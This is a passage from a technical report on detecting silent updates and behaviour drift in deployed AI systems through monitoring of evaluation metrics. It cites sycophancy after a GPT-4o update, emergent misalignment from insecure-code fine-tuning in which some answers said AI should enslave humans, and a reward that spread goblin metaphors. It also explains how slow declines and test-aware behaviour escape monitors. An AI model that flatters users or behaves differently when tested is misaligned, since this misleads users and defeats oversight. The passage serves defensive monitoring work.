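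These results may not carry over to a metric panel, though a delay of three or four rounds for unfamiliar behaviour would be excellent. In the simulation, Yiu and colleagues predicted a single series from 100 observed inputs, whereas a monitor of AI scores has a hundred series and has to infer the factors. Their model also assumes that the covariance of the observation noise is known. To limit computation, it deletes regimes that it has used rarely or not recently, so an old version that returns after a long absence could look new.

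### A library of past versions

A company can do some of the learning before an update arrives. If it still has access to earlier versions of the model, it can run each one through the current battery and store the results as a known regime. Because it knows which version produced each round, it can estimate each version's loadings with ordinary principal components, without the EM algorithm or random starts.

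The company can also run a stored version as often as it likes, so it doesn't have to wait forty nights for forty rounds. The main cost is grading. With a hundred metrics of 200 items each, forty rounds require 800,000 graded items per version. If the company needs only the average scores, ten rounds will estimate each one to within about a third of its nightly standard deviation.

Rounds run back to back may vary less than rounds on different nights, and a monitor that underestimates the normal variation will give false alarms. The company also has to restore the old system prompt, safety filter and tools, since the regime describes the whole system. Outside monitors often can't rerun a version the provider has withdrawn, so they have to rely on the scores they recorded at the time, which stay comparable as long as the battery doesn't change.

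The library restores the fast alarm when old behaviour returns, for instance when a provider reverses an update or quietly routes requests to an older model. It can also catch a new version that resembles a stored one. Suppose a stored version has a hundred independent pass rates, all 2 points lower than the current version's. If a new update lowers 75 of them by 2 points, the first night's scores give an average of 12.5 nats of evidence for the stored version, and the alarm usually sounds at once, though it identifies the wrong version. If the update lowers only 50 of them, the evidence averages zero, and if it lowers 25, the scores favour the current version. The company should therefore keep running the sum-of-squares check, which doesn't require the new behaviour to resemble a stored version.

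The company can also use stored versions to test the alarm. It can join the rounds of one version to those of the next, so it knows exactly when the change happened, and measure the detection delay on its own metrics. If several past updates moved the scores in similar ways, it can look for the same pattern in the next update, which may bring the delay closer to that for a known regime.

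## Do model updates really change many metrics together?

In most cases that AI companies have described, model updates did not change many metrics together. A typical fault altered one kind of behaviour or affected a small share of requests, and the company's own evaluation scores hardly changed. Some training changes behaviour broadly, but no published study appears to have measured how often an ordinary update changes many scores in the same evaluation round.

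The published cases are a biased sample. Companies usually publish an explanation after users complain about something the evaluations missed. If an update lowers half the scores in pre-release testing, the company will probably hold it back, and nobody outside will hear of it.

### Changes that users noticed first

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

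Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The rollout started on a Thursday, and the sycophancy was clear by Sunday.

A panel without a sycophancy metric can't show a change in sycophancy directly. But if users rated the new version much more highly than the old one, a change detector might have flagged the improvement, and someone would have had to find out why. OpenAI's account doesn't give the scores, so outsiders can't check whether ratings rose that much.

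*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that served Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A server misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from the list of candidates.

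Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A pass rate measures only whether the final answer is right, so mistakes the model corrects along the way don't change it.

The routing error began on 5 August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the complaints to the change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public notice of 9 September, mentions that the company had opened an incident the week before, about four weeks after the error began.

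A similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to three separate changes:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks, and it accepted the trade.
- A bug discarded the assistant's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
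- A new line in the system prompt limited final replies to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop.

The table compares the seven changes. The last column counts the days from the start of each change to its first fix or reversal.

| Change | Who was affected | What the company's evaluations showed | Days |
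|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Everyone using the model in ChatGPT | Good results, but no test of sycophancy | 3 |
| Claude routing error | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first | Nothing | 30 |
| Claude stray characters | Some requests to three models | Nothing | 3 to 8 |
| Claude compiler bug | Some Haiku 3.5 requests, probably other models | Nothing | 10 to 18 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | Users who kept the default | Slightly lower scores | 34 |
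| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Sessions resumed after an hour | Nothing at first | 15 |
| Claude Code, length limits | Users of three models | Nothing at first, then 3% on one evaluation | 4 |

The length limits lowered the score on only one evaluation, so separate alarms would probably have caught them sooner than pooling.

The Claude Code changes were also too brief for a switching model to learn. Between 4 March and 20 April, the assistant had less reasoning for 22 days, less reasoning and the memory bug for 12, the bug alone for 3, neither for 6, and the length limits for 4. With nightly testing, even the longest of these periods would provide only about half the 40 rounds that Urga and Wang recommend. To users, the overlapping changes looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. None of them affected the API, the interface through which outside programs use the models, so an outside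 monitor testing through the API would have recorded no change.

### When few requests are affected

If a share s of requests reaches an altered system where a pass rate is Δ points lower, the overall pass rate falls by only sΔ. Information per round is proportional to s², so halving the share of affected requests makes the alarm take about four times as long.

Suppose misrouted requests fail 10 points more often in the earlier panel of a hundred independent pass rates of 80%, each based on 200 items. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. At that share, each pass rate falls by 1.6 points and a round gives 16 nats of evidence, more than enough for an alarm. At the original share of 0.8%, each falls by 0.08 points and a round gives 0.04 nats. Reaching 6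 nats would take 150 nights, but the error stayed near that share for only 24 days.

Users can notice such an error sooner than the average score suggests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the failures came in clusters. McAllister reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A company could look for these clusters by recording which server handled each test and comparing scores between servers instead of between nights.

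This assumes the tests go through the same routing as users' requests. If they run on separate servers, s is zero and extra metrics don't help. After the incident, Anthropic decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### What outsiders can find out

An outside monitor often can't learn from the provider when an update happened. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users without public disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models on 29 questions about the companies' disclosures. One rater worked from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

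The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. All use versioned model names, but only five document a name that stays tied to one fixed version. Eight publish change logs, which mostly cover launches and prices, and at most four of those eight document changes in how existing versions behave. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published safety evaluation.

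The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often behaviour changes, but it does include one example of how often a model is updated. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months, about one every two months. Nightly testing would collect about sixty rounds per release, which is enough to estimate each regime's loadings but too few for a monitor that needs 100 consecutive rounds without a change.

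Abraham and Bucknall also found that a model can behave differently depending on who serves it. For example, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. An outside monitor that switched hosts could mistake the difference for an update. Testing may also breach a provider's terms, since six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking or have clauses against competing products that might cover testing.

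*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known independent comparison of model versions, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code, but did better on questions that require combining several facts.

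This comparison is better evidence for a shift across many metrics than any of the companies' accounts, because several unrelated scores moved between the same two versions. They moved in different directions, though, so a plain average would have hidden much of the change. With only two dates, the comparison can't show whether the scores changed in one update or in several over the three months.

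### Can narrow training have broad effects?

The strongest reason to expect a common shift comes from experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Some of the misaligned answers said AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training requests included an explanation that the insecure code was for a class.

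*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) later suggested a mechanism. Among the patterns of internal activity that differed between the original and fine-tuned models, one associated with toxic characters in the training text had a particularly strong influence on misaligned answers. This is close to what statisticians call a factor. If an update strengthened such a pattern, scores for honesty, harmful advice and hostility could all get worse in the same round.

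These experiments used training data that no company would knowingly include in an update. The effect was also so large that one suitable metric would have been enough to detect it. A fall from 100% to 80% in the pass rate on 200 items would be obvious on the first night. Pooling metrics would matter only if the effect were much weaker and spread across many of them.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a milder case in a real product. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors, because a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured such metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as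 many goblin mentions as the average response without it.

The habit then spread to other styles during training, so a narrow reward did have effects outside its target, though still on only one habit. If a company scored every test separately for each personality, goblin mentions would rise for several personalities while the other test scores stayed the same. No evaluation score collapsed, and the rise was gradual. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI found the first link to the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

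### The general factor in benchmark scores

Across different models, benchmark scores do rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, which means that, for standardised scores, the factor explained at least 58% of each benchmark's variance.

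It is less clear what the factor measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. (Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.) The largest factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance, but Kearns argues that it is partly a stand-in for model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. Size alone accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

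Kearns's own model includes size explicitly and replaces the dominant factor with two of similar importance, which explain 41% and 36% of the shared variance. However, rescaling the scores in the same way but leaving out size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to matter more than the adjustment for size. In a simpler check, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the common movement but far from all of it.

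This matters for monitoring because most updates to a deployed system, such as a new system prompt or safety filter, don't change the model's size. To the extent that the general factor reflects size, these updates can't move the factor.

The number of factors also depends on the tasks and the method. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Social and ethical judgement formed a separate factor from general language understanding. The researchers kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variance. This rule tends to keep more factors than the simulation-based test that Haznitrama and colleagues used.

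A company can't rely on names to group its metrics either. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and found two main dimensions in their scores, the first closely tied to model size. It then tested whether a model's scores on some tasks in a group, such as working memory or social reasoning, helped predict its scores on the others. These groups did no better than random groups of the same size. So three metrics labelled "safety" may not respond to an update in the same way.

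### One model over time

The benchmark studies compare many models, whereas a monitor follows one system over many rounds, and the two kinds of variation can differ. Across people, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, models that are better at coding may also be better at factual questions, even if a single model's scores on the two don't move together from one night to the next.

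A frozen model's metrics may show almost no common movement. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loads the same, unchanging model file (quoted in Willison, 2024). General ability, the factor that separates strong models from weak ones, then has the same value every night. If the battery is also fixed, the scores vary mainly because the model samples its replies at random, and that randomness is largely independent across test items. The cautious nights in the earlier example would disappear, because they came from drawing more borderline prompts.

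In this situation, an update shows up mainly as a change in the average scores. Its loadings hardly matter because there is no factor that varies for the metrics to respond to.

Taking a monitor's factor from a leaderboard would be a serious mistake, because the monitor would treat differences between models as ordinary nightly variation. Suppose general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points on every test. A 2-point drop in all hundred pass rates would then look like a small, routine movement along the factor. It would provide only 0.02 nats of evidence per round, and the alarm would take about 300 nights. If the monitor instead holds the factor fixed from night to night, the same drop provides 25 nats and triggers the alarm on the first night.

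The earlier calculation also overstated the noise in a fixed battery by giving every item an 80% chance of success. If the model instead always passes 70% of the items, always fails 10%, and passes each of the remaining 20% half the time, the average is still 80%, but only the uncertain items vary from night to night. The standard deviation of a 200-item pass rate then falls from 2.8 points to 1.6, and a 2-point drop in one metric provides 0.8 nats of evidence instead of 0.25.

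The standard form of the switching factor model is poorly suited to this kind of panel. Suppose an update comes exactly halfway through the record. Once we subtract the overall average, each metric sits half the shift to one side of zero before the update and the same distance to the other side afterwards. A model that separates regimes only by their loadings uses normal distributions centred on zero. These assign the same likelihood to a pattern and to the same pattern with its signs reversed, so the model can't distinguish the two halves, however large the shift.

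The company can avoid this by measuring each score relative to its average before the update. It can also use a switching model with changing averages and no factors, like Qin and Qu's. For a frozen model on a fixed battery, that simpler model should be enough in most cases. Factors become useful again if the battery draws new prompts each night or something else moves many scores together.

The benchmark studies may still help to predict the direction of a shift, because the general factor might describe part of the difference between a model and its successor. But successive versions of one product are much more alike than 156 models from many developers. Their general ability may barely differ, so an update may mostly bring gains on some tests and losses on others. *Beyond the Mean* found a similar mix of gains and losses among the items of a single benchmark.

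A company with stored versions of its model could measure this directly. It would run each version through the same battery for about ten rounds, subtract each version's average scores from the next version's, and count how many metrics changed by more than the noise. Pooling is worthwhile if more than about three metrics in a hundred usually change, according to Xie and Siegmund's results. The company could also check whether the differences share a pattern, which the alarm could then be designed to detect. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, so a single product could supply several comparisons.

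## What goes wrong when the metrics share the same noise?

When metrics share noise, a monitor takes longer to detect a real change. If the errors of 20 metrics have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, a 2-point drop takes about six rounds to detect instead of two. A monitor that ignores this correlation also gives far more false alarms.

A frozen model's replies vary almost independently across test items. But the equipment that runs and grades the tests adds noise that can move many metrics in the same round.

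### The weak-dependence assumption

Both large-panel methods assume weak dependence, meaning that the idiosyncratic errors are only slightly correlated. For each metric, Urga and Wang sum the absolute values of its error covariances with every metric in the panel, including itself, and require this sum to stay below a fixed limit as the panel grows. Barigozzi and Massacci limit only the average of these sums, so a few metrics may exceed the limit.

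Suppose every error has variance one. If the metrics form groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 inside each group and none between groups, each sum is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 however many groups there are, so the assumption holds. If every pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.2, each sum is 1 + 0.2(N − 1), which is 4.8 for 20 metrics, 20.8 for 100 and 200.8 for 1,000. The sum grows without limit as metrics are added, so the assumption fails.

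### Where the shared noise comes from

One AI judge often scores many metrics. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on five criteria each. A judge with a good overall impression of an essay tended to mark it up on every criterion. After Sunkavalli adjusted for essay quality and judge severity, scores on different criteria still had an average correlation of 0.26 (0.15 to 0.49 for individual judges). In a metric panel, this matters only to the extent that the impressions vary from night to night. If the replies stay the same and the judge repeats its mistakes, the bias is constant and cancels out when we compare two nights.

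Metrics can also share test items. If a company scores accuracy, politeness and refusals on the same 200 replies, an unlucky set of replies affects all three. A change in the mix of users, such as students returning after a holiday, has a similar effect on metrics taken from live conversations.

The serving hardware and software are a third source of noise. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using six programs for running the model. Scores ranged from 73.3% to 84.8%, although five of the six were within 1.2 points of each other. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) averages over several models and benchmarks, and its figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 points from the serving software alone, nearly as large as the sampling noise in a 200-item pass rate. These are differences between setups,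 so they add noise to a monitor only if the setup varies between rounds.

A monitor needs an estimate of how strongly the nightly errors of different metrics correlate when the system is unchanged, but no published study appears to have measured this. A company can estimate it from a period without updates by expressing each score in standard deviations from its usual average, taking the mean across metrics each night, and calculating the variance of that mean over the period. With 20 independent metrics, the variance is 1/20 = 0.05. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, it is 0.24.

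### The cost of a 0.2 correlation

In the earlier example, each metric was an 80% pass rate on 200 items, and an update lowered every pass rate by 2 points, or δ = 0.71 standard deviations. With 20 metrics and independent errors, each round provided 5 nats of evidence.

Now give every pair of errors a correlation of ρ. Since all the metrics have the same shift and the same correlations, their mean contains all the evidence. The update shifts the mean by δ, and its variance is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The rule for a single metric, the squared shift divided by twice the variance, then gives

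information per round = Nδ² / (2(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

For 20 metrics and ρ = 0.2, this is 5/4.8, or 1.04 nats. As N grows, it approaches δ²/(2ρ), which is 1.25 nats.

| Metrics | Nats per round, independent errors | Nats per round, correlation 0.2 | Rounds to reach 6 nats, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.69 | about 9 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.04 | about 6 |
| 100 | 25 | 1.20 | about 5 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1.25 | about 5 |

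Going from 20 metrics to a thousand therefore saves only one round.

A shared error too small to notice in any one metric can still greatly reduce the information the metrics provide together. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the MMLU exam, changing only the date in the system prompt. Over a year of dates, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.78% of its average, more than the variation from batch size, numerical precision or the type of graphics processor. For a pass rate of 80%, that would be about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points of sampling noise. If the date moved all 20 pass rates in the same direction, the correlation between them would be only about 0.05, but the information per round would fall from 5 nats to 2.5. The experiment used only one benchmark, so it didn't test whether different metrics move together. The company can remove this source of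 error by using the same date in every test.

### How ignoring the correlation causes false alarms

Both methods leave error correlations out of the likelihood. This does little harm in a large panel with weak dependence, but when the errors are correlated across the whole panel, the monitor counts one chance fluctuation as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

If we assume independence, the log-likelihood ratio for a round is

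δ × (sum of the standardised scores) − Nδ²/2,

with the signs chosen so that the update raises every score. When nothing has changed, its average is −5 nats for 20 metrics. A false alarm from a single round therefore needs a result 11 nats above average to reach the threshold of 6.

The chance of this depends on the variance of the ratio, which is δ² times the variance of the sum. If the errors are independent, the sum has a variance of 20, so the ratio has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2 nats. A result 11 nats above average is 3.5 standard deviations out, which happens in about one quiet round in 4,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the sum is 20 × 4.8 = 96. The ratio's standard deviation rises to 6.9 nats, so the same result is only 1.6 standard deviations out and happens in about one quiet round in 18. Nightly tests would then produce a false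 alarm about every two and a half weeks instead of every eleven years.

Extra metrics make this worse. With a hundred, the chance is about one in six, whereas it was one in 170,000 for independent errors.

Wu and Wu, in *Sequential Detection of Common Change in High-dimensional Data Stream with Cross-Sectional Dependence*, simulated a different kind of monitor, which keeps a moving average of each of ten data streams and raises an alarm when the sum of the squared averages gets too large. Each average gives the newest observation a weight of 1%. They set the alarm limit to give about 1,000 rounds between false alarms if the streams were independent. They raised the correlation between the streams from 0 to 0.5 while keeping each stream's variance at one, and also tested a corrected version of the monitor that uses the true correlation. The delays below are for a shift of half a standard deviation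 in all ten streams.

| Correlation | Rounds to a false alarm, ignoring correlation | Delay, ignoring correlation | Rounds to a false alarm, corrected | Delay, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 23 | 991 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 682 | 25 | 1,001 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 390 | 27 | 1,001 | 61 |

The uncorrected monitor's detection delay hardly increases, which makes the monitor look better than it is. Correcting it restores the intended false-alarm rate but more than doubles the delay at the highest correlation. The increase in false alarms also depends on how much weight the monitor gives to older observations. With a weight of 5% on the newest observation, the time to a false alarm fell from 1,055 rounds to 216.

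The same mistake affects ordinary comparisons between models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose between pairs of responses. In repeated samples of 100 pairs from one category, a test that counted every vote as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

### Can the model treat shared noise as a factor?

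The model can treat shared noise as another factor. If a noisy judge moves every score, the algorithm can estimate each metric's loading on the judge's noise, and the remaining noise may satisfy weak dependence. This stops the excess false alarms.

However, an update that lowers all the pass rates equally then looks like a night when the judge graded harshly. In the example, the shared part of the noise has a variance of 0.2, so the earlier limit for a shift along a factor, μ²/(2ω²), is again 0.5/(2 × 0.2) = 1.25 nats. Including the factor therefore represents the uncertainty accurately but can't recover the lost information.

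Shifts in other directions become easier to see. Suppose the update raises ten of the pass rates by 2 points and lowers the other ten by 2. Taking the difference between the two groups cancels the shared noise and leaves a variance of 0.8 per metric, so a round supplies 6.25 nats, compared with 5 nats if the errors were independent.

The algorithm also has to find the factor first. It would easily find one that produces a correlation of 0.2, but a factor as weak as the date effect would be hard to distinguish from chance in 20 metrics over 50 nights, even though such a factor halves the information. The alternative is to estimate every error correlation separately. A hundred metrics have 4,950 of these correlations, and Urga and Wang point out that estimating them requires most to be zero or close to it. They know of hardly any results on the problem, even for a panel with a single regime.

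### Subtracting a reference model

The most direct remedy is to test a second, unchanging model in the same round as the deployed one, with the same items, judge and servers, and subtract its scores from the deployed model's. An open-weight model that the company stores itself is a good choice. Noise that affects both models equally cancels out in the difference.

In the example, each error has a variance of one, of which 0.2 is shared and 0.8 is specific to the metric. Subtracting the reference removes the shared 0.2 but adds the reference's own 0.8, so the difference has a variance of 1.6. The 20 differences are now independent and together supply 20 × 0.5/(2 × 1.6) = 3.1 nats. The delay falls from six rounds to two, and adding metrics helps again, since 100 metrics would supply 15.6 nats.

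The company can reduce the added noise by running the reference several times per round and averaging the results. Four runs bring the information back to 5 nats. This may be especially useful for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that the pass rate on a set of programming tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run used. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the standard error of a paired comparison is 4 points with one answer per question and 1 to 2 points with averaging.

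If the metrics share no noise, subtracting a single reference run halves the information. For a uniform shift across N metrics, subtraction helps only when the noise correlation between metrics is above 1/(N + 1), or about 0.05 for 20 metrics.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reran an unmodified model as a control in every session of a fine-tuning experiment. The control showed that scores could vary by up to about 3 points between server instances without any change to the model, so Kaplan advises against reading differences of that size as drift when two models ran on different instances. The evidence for a real server effect is weak, because the differences were barely significant and were no longer significant when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

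The noise has to affect the reference in the same way as the product. If the product runs on a provider's servers and the reference runs on the company's own, subtraction removes the noise caused by the items and the judge, but not the noise caused by the provider's hardware. A pinned older version from the same provider is a closer match, but the provider can withdraw it. One of Sunkavalli's 12 judges became unavailable partway through the study.

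A cheaper control checks only the judge. The company stores some old replies and has the judge rescore them each round. Since the replies don't change, any lasting change in their scores must come from the grading. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of judge versions and found that the average essay score moved by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring 20 essays would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest would take about 100.

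### More judges and separate items

Judges make the same mistakes, so averaging several of them helps less than averaging independent judges would. By the same formula as for correlated metrics, k judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise this above 1/ρ.

| Panel of judges | Average correlation | Worth, in independent judges |
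|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, 10 open-weight judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 6 leading and 5 open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli, 9 judges from 7 model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The last row comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where the best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel. *RoPoLL* (2026) found even higher correlations among 13 judges, between 0.49 and 0.71, which would make a panel of any size worth at most two independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models works better than adding more strong ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and an open-weight one.

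A company should first check how much noise the judge contributes. When Kaplan had the same judge score 600 replies twice, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same, and the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. When the judge adds this little noise, extra test questions improve precision more than extra judges do. However, this check can miss a judge that lets its overall impression affect every criterion, because it may do so in the same way both times.

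Scoring each criterion in a separate call addresses that problem. In Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper judges, it reduced the median correlation between criteria from 0.31 to 0.16. If a company could halve the correlation in the 20-metric example from 0.2 to 0.1, the information would rise from 1.04 to 1.7 nats, and the delay would fall to between three and four rounds.

Giving each metric its own test items also prevents one unlucky set from affecting several metrics. Drawing new items every night keeps the monitor from depending on one fixed set, but each night's scores then also vary with the difficulty of that night's items. Testing the reference model on the same new items removes much of this extra variation.

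### Error bars and thresholds

Answers within a single metric can also be correlated. Kaplan's tests asked each question in six wordings, and the correlation between the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Tripling the variance would cut a pass rate's information to a third, from 0.25 nats to 0.08 in the example.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual formula:

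SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄).

Here n is the number of items, s_ic is the score on item i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. A cluster might be all the wordings of one question. If items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The bootstrap estimates the same standard error without a formula. It repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score each time and measures how much the results vary. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that does this.

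These error bars cover only the variation between items. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge, but evaluators seldom measure these effects (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, 2026).

The company can set the alarm threshold by applying the same idea to whole rounds. It draws rounds at random from a period when the system didn't change, builds many artificial years from them, and runs the monitor on each year. It then chooses the threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms. Each draw must keep all the scores from a round together, because shuffling the metrics separately would destroy the correlation between them.

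In the 20-metric example, a higher threshold fixes the false alarms completely. When all the metrics shift equally, the monitor that ignores the correlation overstates the evidence by a factor of exactly 4.8, so a threshold of 29 nats is equivalent to the intended 6. The monitor gains 5 apparent nats per round and detects the shift in about six rounds, the same as a monitor that uses the correct correlation. For an uneven shift, a higher threshold alone is less efficient, because the monitor still doesn't use the differences between metrics to cancel the shared noise.

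Resampling reproduces only the kinds of noise found in the quiet period. If the provider moves to new servers once a year, a three-month record will probably not include a move, so the threshold won't allow for the noise it causes.

### Noise that lasts for several rounds

Errors can also persist over time, for example when a faulty server stays in use for a week. Urga and Wang limit this correlation in the same way, by requiring the sum of each error's covariances with the errors in all other rounds to stay bounded. Persistence that fades within a few rounds satisfies the condition but still delays the alarm. As with persistent caution, a correlation of 0.5 between successive nights cuts the information per round to a third. Together with the 0.2 correlation between metrics, this leaves 0.35 nats per round and lengthens the delay to about 17 rounds.

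Testing more often doesn't solve the problem, because two rounds an hour apart are more likely to run on the same faulty server than two rounds a day apart. When the company resamples its quiet period, it should draw blocks of consecutive rounds that last longer than the noise usually does.

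## What if the system keeps adapting, or behaves differently when tested?

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss even a large change if it happens slowly enough. If an update changes how a system treats its users but leaves its test scores unchanged, no monitor of those scores can detect the difference.

### Systems that never settle

The switching model needs loadings and average scores that stay fixed within a regime, and transition probabilities that stay fixed throughout. A frozen AI model can meet these conditions. An assistant with memory may not, because what it stores from one conversation affects its replies in the next. As Xie points out, the prompts, replies and user feedback in a deployed system can influence later interactions. If the assistant remembers the test questions, even the nightly evaluation can change it. To avoid this, the company can test a copy that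 includes the current memory, then delete the copy.

Continual training, in which the developer keeps adjusting the model on new data, can move the scores a little every day. Frequent small releases have much the same effect. If a supplier releases a version every week, a nightly monitor gets only seven rounds per regime, but learning the loadings takes about forty.

Agents that interact can also change one another. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) repeatedly sampled recent posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for two months. Consecutive samples used more similar words than samples paired at random. Samples taken several hours apart were already much less similar in average content, and the remaining similarity declined over longer gaps, with no strong weekly cycle. This looks more like continuous drift than a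 switch between two regimes. However, Kopteva measured the population's posts as a whole, so the drift could come from new topics or new agents rather than from changes in any one agent.

### How a slow decline escapes the monitor

In the earlier example with 20 independent pass rates, a monitor usually detects a sudden 2-point drop in two nights. If each pass rate instead falls by 0.02 points a night, the same drop takes 100 nights.

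The monitor tests for a 2-point drop, so a night's scores count as evidence of one only if they average more than 1 point below the baseline. With a fixed baseline, the decline reaches 1 point after 50 nights, and the monitor raises an alarm at around that time. If the baseline is instead the average of the previous 30 nights, it falls along with the scores, which stay only about 0.3 points below it. Each night then provides an average of 3.4 nats of evidence against a change, and the monitor will probably raise no alarm in all 100 nights. If the decline continued for a year, the pass rates would fall by 7 points, but the nightly evidence for a change would be no stronger.

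Drifting loadings can escape in another way. If the loadings start at Λ₀ and change by the same amount D each round, the model becomes

x_t = (Λ₀ + tD) f_t + e_t = Λ₀ f_t + D (t f_t) + e_t.

This is an ordinary factor model with a single regime and a second set of factors, t f_t, so an algorithm that can add factors may describe the drift without a regime switch.

If average scores decline steadily, a model that has to use two regimes fits best when it splits the record in the middle, so it dates a switch to a night when nothing special happened. That date moves as the record grows.

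### Fixed and moving baselines

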